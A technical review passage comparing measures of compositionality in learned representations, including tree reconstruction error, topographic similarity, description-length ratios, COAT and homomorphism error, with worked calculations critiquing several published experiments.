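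The additive function performed much like the linear one because, in these codes, each colour or shape always plays the same role in a description. Multiplying the vector for "blue" by a matrix produces another vector, which the additive function could use for "blue" directly.

With the neural function, TRE was no longer informative. The error was low even for the random and holistic codes, a result Korbak and colleagues attribute to severe overfitting. The context-sensitive code also wrongly got a poor score. If the alphabet has 50 symbols, listing a holistic code for 625 objects takes about 6,900 bits, and the network has 15,150 parameters in which to store it.

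It may seem surprising that plain addition can reproduce a code in which neither symbol corresponds to an attribute. The explanation is that the vectors add up scores for symbols, and the highest score wins. For the rotated code, let the score of the symbol that stands for a difference of t be

2·t·d₁ − 2·t·d₂ − t²

The colour's vector supplies the first term and the shape's vector supplies the other two. The score is highest when t = d₁ − d₂, the correct symbol. Multiplying all the scores by a large enough number brings that symbol's probability as close to 1 as we like, so the error can approach zero. Similar constructions work for the other five complex codes, provided the entangled code doesn't wrap round.

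When the sum does wrap round, an additive function cannot fit the code. In the five-by-five code with modulus 5, each first symbol occurs exactly once with every colour and once with every shape. Raising a symbol's score for one colour therefore improves the fit for one object of that colour and worsens it for the other four. The best additive fit gives each of the five symbols a probability of 1/5 for every object, which is no better than guessing without seeing the objects. Its loss is log₂5 ≈ 2.32 bits per symbol, or 4.64 bits per object. Randomly shuffling the same 25 messages among the objects would almost certainly make some symbols occur more often with some colours than with others. The additive function could use these differences to improve its fit, so TRE would rate the shuffled code as *more* compositional than the entangled one.

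The next table shows the results for five colours and five shapes. Its last column gives the lowest error that the additive or linear function can approach.

| Code | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement | TRE (bits per object) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol per attribute | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Order-sensitive | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotated | −0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Entangled, modulus 10 | −0.35 | 0 | 0 |
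| Entangled, modulus 5 | −0.5 | 0 | 4.64 |

Korbak and colleagues don't give the modulus for their experiment with 25 colours and shapes. The good TRE score suggests that it was large enough to prevent wrapping, perhaps 50, since the modulus in the printed example is also twice the number of values. If so, their experiment didn't test TRE on the code that Kharitonov and Baroni designed. A combining function that can multiply entries of the two vectors as well as add them could reproduce that code, but a researcher would have to think of using one.

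### The choice of distance

The distance δ affects the ranking as much as the combining function does. For messages, Andreas represented each symbol as a row of zeros with a single 1, and added up the absolute differences between these rows and their approximations. The table below shows the results of using this distance and the cross-entropy on the four-object codes from the beginning, with the additive function in both cases. In the "swapped" code, *c* and *d* exchange meanings for red objects.

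| Code | Messages | TRE, absolute differences | TRE, cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | ac, ad, bc, bd | 0 | 0 |
| Half-regular | ac, ad, be, bf | 1 | 0 |
| Swapped | ac, ad, bd, bc | 1 | 1 |
| Arbitrary | fa, dc, ea, ba | 1.5 | 0 |

On the four-object codes, absolute differences give a sensible ranking, but cross-entropy gives the arbitrary code a perfect score and the swapped code, which follows a simple rule, the worst. Four objects are too few for a fair test, because even addition is flexible enough to memorise most codes of that size. On the larger example, with five colours and five shapes, absolute differences do badly, giving the rotated code an error of 2 per object, the same as filling every approximation with zeros. Neither version of TRE handles both sets of codes well, although both satisfy Andreas's definition and use the same combining function.

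### Restricting the rule or charging for it

TRE deals with arbitrary rules by excluding them in advance. Elmoznino and colleagues instead allow any rule but add its description length, K(f), to the denominator of C(Z). With cross-entropy as the distance, the total TRE is the number of bits needed to correct a representation once its parts and rule are known. This is the K(Z|W,f) term in C(Z), but TRE leaves out K(f). The neural combining function lowered TRE for holistic codes by moving their arbitrary content from the corrections into the rule, where TRE doesn't count it.

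A calculation with 25 colours and 25 shapes shows the effect of counting the length of a code's instructions. Suppose a code uses each of the 625 possible two-letter messages over a 25-letter alphabet exactly once, and the objects come in random order. Listing the messages without knowing the objects takes log₂(625!) ≈ 4,909 bits. Because the attributes are known here, the relevant score is language-system compositionality, C^L(Z), which divides this length by the length of the shortest description given the attributes. The lengths in the table include an allowance of 100 bits for the instructions of each rule-governed code.

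| Code | What the description must contain | Bits | C^L(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A symbol for each colour and each shape | 268 | 18 |
| Entangled, modulus 25 | A numbering of colours, shapes and both sets of symbols | 435 | 11 |
| Holistic | A message for every object | 4,909 | 1 |

The entangled code scores somewhat lower than the regular code and far higher than the holistic one. This seems right if complicated rules still count as rules. Nobody had to decide beforehand that remainders were an acceptable operation, because the instructions for calculating them take few bits. Unlike TRE, this score doesn't reward a constant code.

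The table assumes, however, that someone has found the rule. An estimator that tried only additive functions would, like TRE, give the entangled code about the same score as the holistic one. TRE's restriction is at least explicit, and anyone can calculate TRE by standard optimisation once they have chosen the function and the distance.

A measure that penalises complex rules also has to use the length of each rule's shortest description, which the number of adjustable parameters doesn't measure. With a 50-symbol alphabet, the linear function has 20,000 numbers in its two matrices, more than the neural function has in total. But for these codes the matrices add nothing to what plain addition can express, so a good description would leave them out.

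### Synonyms, filler and words made of letters

*What Meaning-Form Correlation Has to Compose With* (Mickus, Bernard and Paperno, 2020) tested topographic similarity, under the name "meaning-form correlation", on artificial languages with complications more typical of human language. The languages described objects with five yes-or-no features. They varied in how many features were merged into a single unanalysable expression, how many synonyms they had, how many meaningless symbols each message contained and how many messages each meaning had. The researchers generated 50 languages for every combination of these settings.

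Merging features lowered the correlation, as it should, but so did changes that left the rule for combining parts intact. In a linear model of the results, merging four of the five features lowered the correlation by 0.11, adding one meaningless symbol to every message lowered it by 0.10, and giving each feature value three synonyms lowered it by 0.14. Some partly or fully compositional languages had no statistically significant correlation. Mickus and colleagues conclude that the correlation alone can't establish or rule out compositionality, though it may still be useful as a diagnostic.

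Alphabet size matters too. Most of the codes above have enough symbols to give each attribute value its own, whereas human languages build words from a few individually meaningless sounds. In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025) imitated this by giving artificial languages fewer characters than attribute values, so that each value needed a string of characters. In some languages these strings stayed whole, as "play" and "ed" do in "played". In others they were interleaved, as in "sang", where the tense-marking vowel interrupts the root. A "fusion" language had one string for each combination of values, much as the Spanish ending *-amos* expresses person, number and tense at once.

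| Language | Topographic similarity | Change after merging the best pair of attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Strings kept whole | 0.63 | −0.24 |
| Strings interleaved | 0.62 | −0.24 |
| Fusion | 0.24 | +0.18 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Topographic similarity was about the same for whole and interleaved strings, which is reasonable because both languages are fully systematic. But neither language scored close to 1, probably because strings for different values share some characters by chance, which affects the distance between messages. A trained network that scores 0.6 could therefore be using a perfectly regular code with a small alphabet.

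The last column shows a measure that Gilberti and colleagues designed to detect fusion. It treats two attributes as one, recalculates topographic similarity, and keeps the best result over all pairs of attributes. The score rose only for the fusion language. The measure lets the data determine the parts only to a limited extent, since it considers only merged pairs of the attributes that the researcher supplied. It wouldn't recognise the entangled code, whose parts are a difference and a sum.

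*Information Structure in Mappings* measures four kinds of variation separately: synonymy, homonymy (one symbol with several meanings), freedom of word order and entanglement. Entanglement is lowest when each attribute has its own positions in the message. According to this work, a highly entangled language can be compositional, but not if every position encodes every attribute. Korbak and colleagues would disagree, since both symbols in their entangled code depend on both attributes. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) objects that all four measures assume that each piece of meaning occupies a single position. That assumption is too narrow for languages with far more possible messages than meanings, where a piece of meaning may span several symbols.

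### Recovering the parts instead of scoring the whole

Another test is to extract a dictionary from a code and compare it with the true one. This is more demanding than checking a measure's score, which can be right for the wrong reason, because the individual entries have to be correct. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) presents CSAR, an algorithm that extracts a dictionary of *morphemes*, the smallest meaningful pieces of a language. It calculates the mutual information between every string of symbols and every set of meanings, adds the pair with the highest value to the dictionary, removes that pair from the data, and repeats.

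Boldt and Mortensen tested CSAR on generated languages with known dictionaries. They switched eleven complications on and off in combination, including synonyms, meaningless symbols and shuffled word order. CSAR recovered the dictionaries much better than established methods for aligning words in translation. Most of its errors were nearly correct entries, such as one with an extra symbol. It did worst when samples were small, strings overlapped, or one form expressed several meanings at once.

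The generated languages don't include one whose symbols encode sums and differences, but we can work out what CSAR would do with the entangled code for five colours and five shapes. The mutual information between a whole message and the object it describes is 0.24 bits, while no smaller pairing exceeds 0.10. CSAR would therefore list all 25 messages as separate entries, as it would for a holistic code. This output is correct in that no single symbol has a fixed meaning in terms of colour or shape, but it doesn't include the rule that relates the messages to the objects.

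Bosc (2022), in *Varying Meaning Complexity to Explain and Measure Compositionality*, proposes changing the task instead of the analysis. Bosc argues that languages are easier to analyse when some of the meanings agents discuss are simpler than others, and introduces a measure called concatenability for such languages. The context-sensitive code of Korbak and colleagues includes simpler meanings of this kind, because some of its messages give only a colour or only a shape.

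### Rules that people don't see

Perkins (2021), in *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not*, tested both measures and people on a further set of codes. The starting point was a plain code that wrote one short word for each attribute, one after another. Perkins then changed the messages in several ways:

- The *permuted* code rearranges the letters of every message in the same fixed order.
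- The *cumulative* code replaces each letter with a running total. With four letters numbered from 0 to 3, the message 1, 2, 0, 3 becomes 1, 3, 3, 2.
- The *projected* code passes every message through the same random matrix and keeps the highest-scoring letter in each position.
- The *reordered* code changes the order of the words according to the value of the last attribute, much as some French adjectives come before the noun and others after it.

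Perkins scored the codes with topographic similarity, both disentanglement measures, a version of TRE and a new entropy-based measure. All five gave low scores to every code except the plain and permuted ones. TRE thus failed on rule-governed codes, although it had succeeded in the experiment by Korbak and colleagues. The results are compatible because Perkins used the form of TRE that Andreas had applied to messages, which combines vectors linearly and adds up absolute differences. A linear function can't calculate running totals that wrap round, or make one attribute determine where the words for the others go.

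Neural networks learned some of these codes fairly quickly. A one-layer LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, needed 1.6 times as many training steps for the reordered code as for the plain one, 2.2 times as many for the projected code and 7 times as many for the cumulative code. It hadn't reached the target accuracy on a holistic code after 20 times as many steps. So the rules helped the network learn even where all five measures gave low scores.

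Perkins argues that current measures reflect the kind of compositionality that people recognise. In Perkins's experiment, online workers learned codes that used abbreviations such as "grn" and "tri" to describe coloured shapes, and then wrote the messages for combinations they hadn't seen. They got about 70% right for the reordered code, 20% for the permuted code and at most 4% for the projected and cumulative codes. When the words were unfamiliar strings of letters, people did badly on every code.

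These results support only part of the argument. The scores match people's ability to use the rule for the projected and cumulative codes, but not for the other two. The permuted code scored high although most people couldn't use its rule, and the reordered code scored low although most people could.

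## What can be measured when the generating program is unknown?

A trained network gives researchers only its activations, without the sentences, semantics function and noise that the generating program supplied in the synthetic tests. To score one of its layers with C(Z), they have to find sentences that compress the activations well and a function that interprets those sentences, then estimate how many bits each takes. Elmoznino and colleagues propose a method for doing this but haven't built it. Their results on trained systems use C^L(Z), the version in which the sentences come from an outside source. Other researchers control the inputs instead and examine how a network's representations respond to them.

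### A network that would invent the sentences

The proposed method uses a *discrete auto-encoder*, a network that converts each row into a sequence of symbols and then tries to rebuild the row from them. It has three parts:

1. An encoder, e, turns a row z into a sentence e(z).
2. A language model, p_w, assigns a probability to every sentence.
3. A decoder, f, turns the sentence into the centre and spread of a normal distribution for the row.

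Training adjusts all three to minimise, over all rows, the sum of

−log p_w(e(z)) − log N(z; f(e(z)))

where N is the probability of the true row under the decoder's distribution. The first term is the cost of the sentence and the second is the cost of the corrections. The lengths of p_w and f are missing from the sum. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest either relying on the tendency of neural networks to find simple solutions or adding penalties that favour simple ones, and estimating the two lengths after training.

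The main difficulty is that networks learn through small adjustments, while switching from one symbol to another is a jump. The most popular discrete auto-encoder, the VQ-VAE, works around this with approximate gradients, but its training is often unstable and can collapse. If the encoder gave every row the same sentence, the estimated C(Z) would be 1 however compositional the layer was. Elmoznino and colleagues also consider encoders that start by blending several symbols and gradually narrow to one.

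Even if training succeeded, the score would partly depend on the maximum sentence length and vocabulary size the user chose, because fine detail can count as words or as corrections. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* describes a similar problem with its own definition. Practical coding schemes can shift information between the model and the remainder, so an estimate depends on the procedures that produced it.

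No one appears to have published an implementation of the auto-encoder proposal. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) cites the definition of C(Z) as related work. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) describes several systems that learn discrete codes, including one whose codes correspond to separate factors in images, but notes that this system needed training designed to produce them. Measuring C(Z) is harder because the network that produced the activations is already trained, and it may not have been trained to use symbols.

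### Prequential coding

When the sentences are given, the remaining task is to estimate K(Z|W), the number of bits needed to describe the representation to someone who has the sentences. Elmoznino and colleagues use *prequential coding*, short for "predictive sequential", which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces to work by Dawid in 1984. A sender and a receiver both have the sentences and the same learning algorithm:

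1. The untrained model predicts the first row from its sentence. The sender transmits the true row, which takes −log₂ p bits if the model gave it probability p.
2. Both sides train the model on that row and its sentence, and so obtain the same model.
3. The new model predicts the second row, the sender transmits it at the new price, and both sides train again.
4. They continue until the receiver has every row. The estimate is the total number of bits sent.

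As an example, suppose each object in the four-object codes from the beginning appears twice. A simple learner predicts the colour from the first letter and the shape from the second. It gives each possible meaning of a letter the probability (times the letter has had that meaning + 1) / (times the letter has appeared + 2). A second learner memorises whole messages in a similar way, with 4 in place of 2 because there are four objects. The table gives the number of bits needed to encode each object, for the regular code and for the swapped code, in which *c* and *d* exchange meanings for red objects.

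| Object | Regular code, letter by letter | Swapped code, letter by letter | Either code, whole messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue circle | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| red square | 2.00 | 2.58 | 2.00 |
| blue square | 1.17 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| red circle | 1.17 | 2.17 | 2.00 |
| blue circle | 0.83 | 1.42 | 1.32 |
| red square | 0.83 | 1.74 | 1.32 |
| blue square | 0.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| red circle | 0.64 | 1.64 | 1.32 |
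| Total | 9.3 | 14.5 | 13.3 |

In the regular code, the blue square takes fewer bits to encode than either of the first two objects, although its message, *ad*, is new. The learner has already seen *a* with blue and *d* with a square, so it gives each letter probability 2/3. The message therefore has probability 4/9 and takes −log₂(4/9) ≈ 1.17 bits. In the swapped code, what the learner picked up about *c* from the blue circle leads to a worse prediction for the red square.

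The total is an upper bound on K(Z|W) because the transmitted bits, together with the learning algorithm, form a program that rebuilds Z from the sentences. The shortest such program can't be longer, but it may be much shorter. The swapped code follows a simple rule that neither learner can express, so both totals are loose bounds, though the memoriser's happens to be tighter. Overestimating K(Z|W) makes C^L(Z) too low.

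Researchers usually retrain real networks after each block of items instead of after each item, but the bound can still be good. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports that a network encoded the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in 4,100 bits, about 2% of the length of a plain list.

Elmoznino and colleagues also describe a way to split the total. After seeing all eight items, the letter-by-letter learner would need 0.53 bits per object in the regular code, or 4.2 bits for all eight. They would attribute the other 5.1 bits to the semantics function, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats this kind of excess the same way. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls the split "not rigorous" but useful for a crude estimate. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) has since proved that the excess is an upper bound on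 a description length for the trained parameters, measured against the distribution of parameters that the learning algorithm produces. That length is not K(f), though. Computing the ratio doesn't require the split, but reporting the length of the semantics function separately does.

### Sixty-four objects, counted in two ways

In the first application, Elmoznino and colleagues trained pairs of networks to play a communication game. The 64 objects had two attributes with eight values each, and the messages had two symbols from an alphabet of eight. Some pairs trained normally. Others used *iterated learning*, in which the experimenters periodically reset the networks and pretrain them on messages from the previous generation. This favors codes that new networks learn quickly.

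Normal training rewards only successful communication, and only a tiny share of the 64! possible one-to-one codes are regular. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* proves the related result that codes chosen only to be short and unambiguous are on average far more complex than compositional ones.

As expected, iterated learning produced a much shorter prequential code and a higher C^L(Z) than normal training, and it also scored higher on topographic similarity. The languages from normal training had a C^L(Z) of 1, the minimum. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that these languages are entirely arbitrary, and they present the fact that absolute values of C^L(Z) have a meaning as an advantage of the measure.

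However, the two lengths in the ratio seem to cover different items. The numerator is 64 × log₂64 = 384 bits, enough to name each of the 64 objects once. For the denominator, the researchers generated 50 messages per object, or 3,200 pairs. They held out 400 and encoded the rest in blocks of 50. They mention no rescaling. The next table uses the published set-up to calculate scores, not reported in the paper, for an arbitrary code with one fixed message per object under different ways of counting.

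| Items counted | Numerator (bits) | Denominator (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each object once, in both lengths | 296 | 296 | 1 |
| All 3,200 pairs, in both lengths | 18,900 | 296 | 64 |
| 64 objects in the numerator, 2,800 pairs in the denominator | 384 | at least 470 | at most 0.8 |

The 296 bits specify which of the 64! codes is in use. Listing 64 different objects in random order takes the same number of bits, since each object can appear only once. When every pair appears 50 times, even an arbitrary dictionary saves many bits, so a score of 1 no longer indicates an arbitrary code. The last row follows the published description and assumes an ideal memoriser. The untrained network needs about 6 bits for each of the first 50 pairs, or about 300 bits in total. A perfectly regular code would therefore score at most about 1.3, and an arbitrary code would score below the supposed minimum.

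The released software may rescale one of the lengths in a way that the paper doesn't mention. Rescaling the average number of bits per pair to 64 pairs would not help, because an arbitrary code would then score up to about 36. A smaller problem is that the researchers used the held-out pairs to decide when to stop each round of training, so a receiver without those pairs would need to be told the stopping points. At 7 bits for each of the 55 retrainings, this would take another 385 bits.

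The ranking holds despite these problems, because both kinds of language have the same numerator and went through the same procedure. However, the normal languages' score does not show that they are entirely arbitrary.

### Four languages and one embedding model

The second application concerns the long-standing question in linguistics of whether all natural languages are equally compositional. Elmoznino and colleagues used a model to translate 414,010 English image captions into French, Spanish, German and Japanese, then used a multilingual embedding model to represent each sentence's meaning as a vector. They left English out of the comparison because the embedding model had probably been trained on far more English than any other language.

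Elmoznino and colleagues assumed that K(Z) was the same for every language instead of estimating it, so they could calculate only relative scores, with German set to 1. For the denominator, they took a network with the same architecture as the embedding model, kept its trained word vectors, reset the other weights and measured how quickly it learned to reproduce the sentence vectors. The resulting code lengths for the four languages were very similar. Japanese had the shortest, so its score was slightly higher. Topographic similarity was −0.2 for Japanese and close to zero for the other languages. They interpret the nearly equal scores as support for the view that languages are equally compositional.

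The embedding model could produce much of this result by itself, because its developers trained it to give a sentence and its translations similar vectors. If those vectors were identical, all four languages would have the same table Z, and the numerators would be equal whatever the languages were like. The assumption would then hold because of how the model was trained, and we could not infer from it how much French or Japanese can express.

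Even with equal numerators, the denominators can differ, because one language's sentences could be harder to map to the shared vectors than another's. But several other choices make a difference hard to detect. Every sentence is a translation of a short English caption. The word vectors come from the embedding model, so the bits needed to learn what the words mean aren't counted. The corrections may also be much longer than the semantics function, which would hide differences in its length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vectors contain 100 million bits of detail that no model can predict from the sentences, and that the semantics function takes 2 million bits for one language and 4 million for another. One function is twice as long as the other, but the scores differ by only 2%.

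Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that the translation and embedding models may be better at some languages than others, and that the embedding vectors are a flawed proxy for meaning. A useful check would be to damage one language in a known way, for example by replacing every common pair of neighbouring German words with a single new code word while leaving those vectors unchanged. If the altered German scored about the same as the original, the four languages' near-equal scores would mean little. The altered text would need new word vectors, so the check would also have to account for learning them.

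### Scenes in which objects hide one another

Xie, Morcos and colleagues (2022), in *COAT*, controlled the images that a network sees and made no attempt to find sentences. COAT stands for Compositional Object Algebra Test. Each test case has four computer-generated scenes. Scene B is scene A with some objects added, and scene D is scene C with the same objects added in the same places. If adding those objects always changes the representation z by the same vector, then

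z_B − z_A + z_C = z_D

The four points then form a parallelogram. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the error in this equation to the average error when a random image replaces D. A perfect parallelogram scores 100%, and a representation scores 0% if its error with D equals the average error with a random image.

Raw pixels can satisfy the equation without representing objects. Suppose a pixel has the value 0 in scene A and 5 in scene B, where a new object covers it. If the pixel is also 0 in scene C, the equation correctly predicts 5 for scene D. But if scene C already has an object with the value 3 in front, the new object is hidden behind it, so the pixel stays at 3 in scene D while the equation predicts 8. Xie and colleagues therefore selected 1,600 cases with strong occlusion from 100,000 scenes.

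Occlusion reduced the score of raw pixels only from 97% to 75%. A second safeguard was to include decoy images. Some showed the scene with one object missing or in the wrong colour, size, shape or material. Others were made by calculating B − A + C pixel by pixel. A representation receives a score only if the true scene D fits the equation better than each kind of decoy significantly more than half the time. Raw pixels would always fail against the pixel-by-pixel decoys, because in pixel space those decoys fit the equation perfectly.

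Xie and colleagues first tested the measure on two constructed representations, a list of every object's attributes and a random linear mixture of that list. Both scored 100%, as they should, but the trained networks scored much lower. Slot attention and IODINE are networks that divide a scene into "slots", ideally one for each object.

| Representation | Score without occlusion (%) | Score with occlusion (%) |
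|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 97.2 | 75.5 |
| Slot attention | not reported | 48.6 |
| Slot attention, duplicate slots removed | not reported | 60.7 |
| Slot attention, duplicate and invisible slots removed | 83.8 | 77.1 |
| IODINE | not reported | 47.5 |

Slot attention scored about 96 out of 100 on a standard measure of object segmentation. But it often assigned two slots to one object, and slots that contributed nothing to the reconstructed image still held varying content. It exceeded the pixel baseline only after the researchers used the network's decoder to remove the duplicate and non-contributing slots. Two networks without slots, an ordinary auto-encoder and a variant designed to separate factors, failed the decoy test.

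A manufactured table of vectors can't reveal this kind of failure, because there are no inputs to compare the vectors with. C(Z) and topographic similarity might both be high for a layer that did little more than copy its input. COAT can show whether a network has added structure that the pixels lacked, but it tests for only one rule, in which adding an object always adds the same vector. A network that combined objects by another simple rule, such as the remainders in the entangled code, would get a low score.

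The same kind of baseline is useful for language models. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) examined features that sparse autoencoders find in a model's activations, and used randomly rotated coordinates as a control. The residual from a first-order approximation was lower for the learned features than for the random coordinates in all 33 comparisons. It also usually fell from early to late layers, but it fell for the random coordinates too, in eight of nine comparisons. So part of the trend comes from having less computation left after a late layer, rather than from the learned features.

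### Sentences with a known number of free choices

In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) controlled the text that language models read. They generated 17-word sentences from a fixed template with 12 open positions, such as a nationality, a job, a colour and an animal, each filled from its own list of 50 words. In one data set, the program chose all 12 words independently. In others, it chose neighbouring words together in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three independent choices. Every word remained equally common across the data sets.

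Lee and colleagues call a data set more compositional when it has more free choices, because the same words then express more meanings. Grouping the words reduces the number of combinations that occur but keeps the meanings literal. This differs from increasing the chunk size in the lookup-table test, where each chunk had an arbitrary meaning and all combinations still occurred. In terms of C(Z), Lee and colleagues changed how much the sentences express, while chunk size changes the length of the rule for interpreting them.

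They then measured the *intrinsic dimension* of the models' representations, which is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying among the points. A curved line through a room has intrinsic dimension 1, although each point on it has three coordinates. Their estimator uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. In dimension d, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability 1/2^d, which is half the time on a line, a quarter of the time on a surface and about once in a thousand in ten dimensions. They also counted how many linear directions it took to capture 99% of the variance.

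In every fully trained model, more free choices gave a higher intrinsic dimension. The models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and seven sizes of Pythia, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens and didn't grow with model size, while the linear dimension was in the thousands for larger models and grew in proportion to layer width.

As a control, Lee and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, which destroys the meaning but keeps the vocabulary. Early in training, the intrinsic dimension reflected the number of free choices even for shuffled text, so the effect can appear without any grasp of meaning. After about 1,000 training steps, the effect had largely disappeared for shuffled text but remained for normal text. The models began to improve on language tasks at about the same time. They conclude that the intrinsic dimension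 comes to reflect meaning, while the linear dimension continues to reflect the variety of word forms.

They also estimated the description length of each data set with gzip, a common file compressor. The estimate had a correlation of between 0.86 and 1 with the linear dimension for seven of the nine models, but did not correlate significantly with the intrinsic dimension for any model. Description lengths estimated with a general-purpose compressor may therefore reflect the surface of the text more closely than its meaning.

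A manufactured representation can't show when a property emerges during training, or whether a real model preserves the free choices in its input. Intrinsic dimension can be measured in a real model, but it doesn't reveal the parts or the rule that combines them. Lee and colleagues note that it measures how complex the features are without identifying them. A layer that encoded 12 continuously varying quantities, such as positions and temperatures, could have the same intrinsic dimension as one that encoded 12 discrete words.

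## Does a high compositionality score predict generalisation to new combinations?

Most checks on a measure of compositionality depend on somebody's judgment about which codes deserve a high score. One exception is to test whether the score predicts how well a network generalises, which researchers can measure by counting correct answers. They look for compositional representations largely because they hope that networks with such representations will handle new combinations of familiar things, such as a cow on a beach. A useful measure should therefore predict which networks will do so.

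Elmoznino and colleagues argue that compositionality in their sense should go with generalisation, because the semantics function behind a high C(Z) is simple and accurate, and such functions usually fit new data too. They leave testing this hypothesis to future work. The argument also has a gap, because the network need not represent new images according to the rule that describes its representations of familiar ones. The semantics function gives a vector for every sentence, including combinations missing from the table, but the network's weights determine how it represents a new image.

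### Smaller drops, lower rewards

Andreas made an early attempt at this test in 2019, using a communication game in which each message described two objects with two attributes each. A third of the possible object pairs never appeared in training. Lower tree reconstruction error correlated with a smaller drop in reward between familiar and new pairs (r = 0.50). But it also correlated with lower reward overall (r = 0.57), largely because of the trivial languages mentioned earlier, which do equally badly on familiar and new pairs and so have a drop close to zero.

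Both correlations remained when Andreas kept only the pairs of networks that earned more than half the maximum reward on new objects (0.60 and 0.38). Low error wasn't necessary for good generalisation either. Two languages with errors of 4.30 and 2.96 earned almost the same reward on new objects, 0.61 and 0.59. A small drop in performance on new objects is of little use to someone who needs correct answers, and lower error was associated with fewer correct answers.

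### An error whose target is an average

An and Du (2026) report a much stronger result in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*. They trained small transformers on commands modelled on the SCAN benchmark. A command such as "jump twice then walk" combines actions, modifiers and a connector, and the network has to write out the resulting sequence of actions. In the main experiment, the training commands contained at most two actions and the test commands contained five to twelve.

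Their measure, *homomorphism error*, applies Montague's equation to the network's vectors. If "twice" always does the same thing, some fixed operation should turn the vector for "jump" into the vector for "jump twice". For a modifier m and an expression e, the error is the average of

‖Φ(m(e)) − ★ₘ(Φ(e))‖²

where Φ gives the network's vector at a chosen layer and ★ₘ is an operation fitted for that modifier. A similar error for connectors uses an operation that takes two vectors.

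An and Du inserted between 0 and 15 meaningless words into the training commands. As the noise increased, the modifier error rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on the long commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A quadratic curve relating average accuracy to average error accounted for 73% of the variation (R² = 0.73). But the noise could have changed error and accuracy independently, and the number of meaningless words might predict accuracy just as well. Comparing networks that trained on the same data but differ in accuracy would be more informative. Varying the number of layers between one and ten might have produced such networks, but it had little effect on either error or accuracy.

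A more serious problem is what An and Du use as the vector for the whole phrase. They define it as the average of the vectors for its words:

Φ(jump twice) = ½ (h_jump + h_twice)

An operation that receives both word vectors can achieve zero error on any representation by averaging them. The connector error uses such an operation. The paper gives two versions of the modifier error. The operation receives both vectors in the training version, but only the action vector in the evaluation version.

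The evaluation version is not trivial, but it measures something odd, namely how well the action's vector predicts the modifier's. The action's vector already supplies half of the target, so the error is a quarter of the squared error in that prediction. In this kind of transformer, the vector for "twice" depends on all the words before it, including the meaningless ones, so noise could make that vector more variable and raise the error even if the network combined meanings just as well as before.

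A control that replaces the network's vectors with random numbers would expose the problem. The table shows how much of the target's variance the best linear operation would explain in that control. These figures follow from the published definitions and are not in the paper.

| Version | Vectors the operation receives | New random vector at each occurrence | One fixed random vector per word |
|---|---|---|---|
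| Modifier error, training | Action and modifier | 100% | 100% |
| Modifier error, evaluation | Action only | 50% | 100% |
| Connector error | Both parts | 100% | 100% |

A measure of learned structure should detect none in random numbers. The reported errors need not be exactly zero, because An and Du average them over three families of operations, one of which is purely bilinear and can multiply the entries of two vectors but can't average them. A better target would be a vector that the network computes for the phrase, such as the one at its last word, with the vectors for the parts taken from other commands.

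An and Du also added the modifier error to the training objective. Across five random seeds, this lowered the modifier error (p = 0.00011) and modestly improved accuracy on long commands (p = 0.023). They interpret this as causal evidence that compositional structure helps. But the added term uses the version of the error that averaging can satisfy perfectly, so it may not have encouraged that structure. It could also have encouraged smaller vectors, since halving every vector divides a squared error by four. The improvement in accuracy may be real, but attributing it to compositionality would require comparing the added term with another penalty, such as one on the size of the vectors.

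### Perfect parts, wrong answers

Even a representation that is compositional by construction can fail to support generalisation. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, explain why for *kernel models*, here meaning models that train only a weighted sum of a fixed representation's entries. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

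They prove that such a model's response to a new input is a sum of values, one for each component and each combination of components in the input that appeared in training. If inputs have two components, a new pair contains no familiar combination, so the response is f₁(first) + f₂(second). This rules out some tasks. Suppose A and B belong to one class and D and E to another, and the task is to decide whether two items belong to the same class. The responses to the matching pairs AB and DE have the same total as the responses to the mismatched pairs AE and DB, because the same four values go into both. The model therefore can't score both matching pairs above both mismatched ones.

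The model can also fail at a task that suits it. In one example, each component stands for a number from −4 to 4, the model has to give the sum, and the training pairs all contain a 0. To fit the pair (3, 0), the model can attach the answer to the 3 or to the combination of 3 and 0. Gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data, which means splitting the answer between the two. The share attached to the combination is lost when the 3 appears with a new partner. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this *memorisation leak*, and show that the model multiplies every correct answer by

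m = pS / [1 + (p − 2)S]

S is the relative strength with which the representation encodes each single component, and it is at most 0.5. p is the number of values whose pairs all appear in training. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 2/3, so the model outputs 4⅔ for 3 + 4. With p = 3, it outputs 6.

Topographic similarity would give no warning. With two components, any two different inputs differ in either one or both, and under the assumption about similarity, each case has its own fixed distance between representations. The correlation is therefore exactly 1 for every positive S. With S = 0.05 and p = 1, however, the model gives only about 5% of the correct sum. (This comparison follows from the definitions and is not in the paper.)

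Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained deep networks, including convolutional networks on pairs of handwritten digits. The networks' outputs for new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor, and training on more values generally brought the outputs closer to the correct sums, as the formula predicts.

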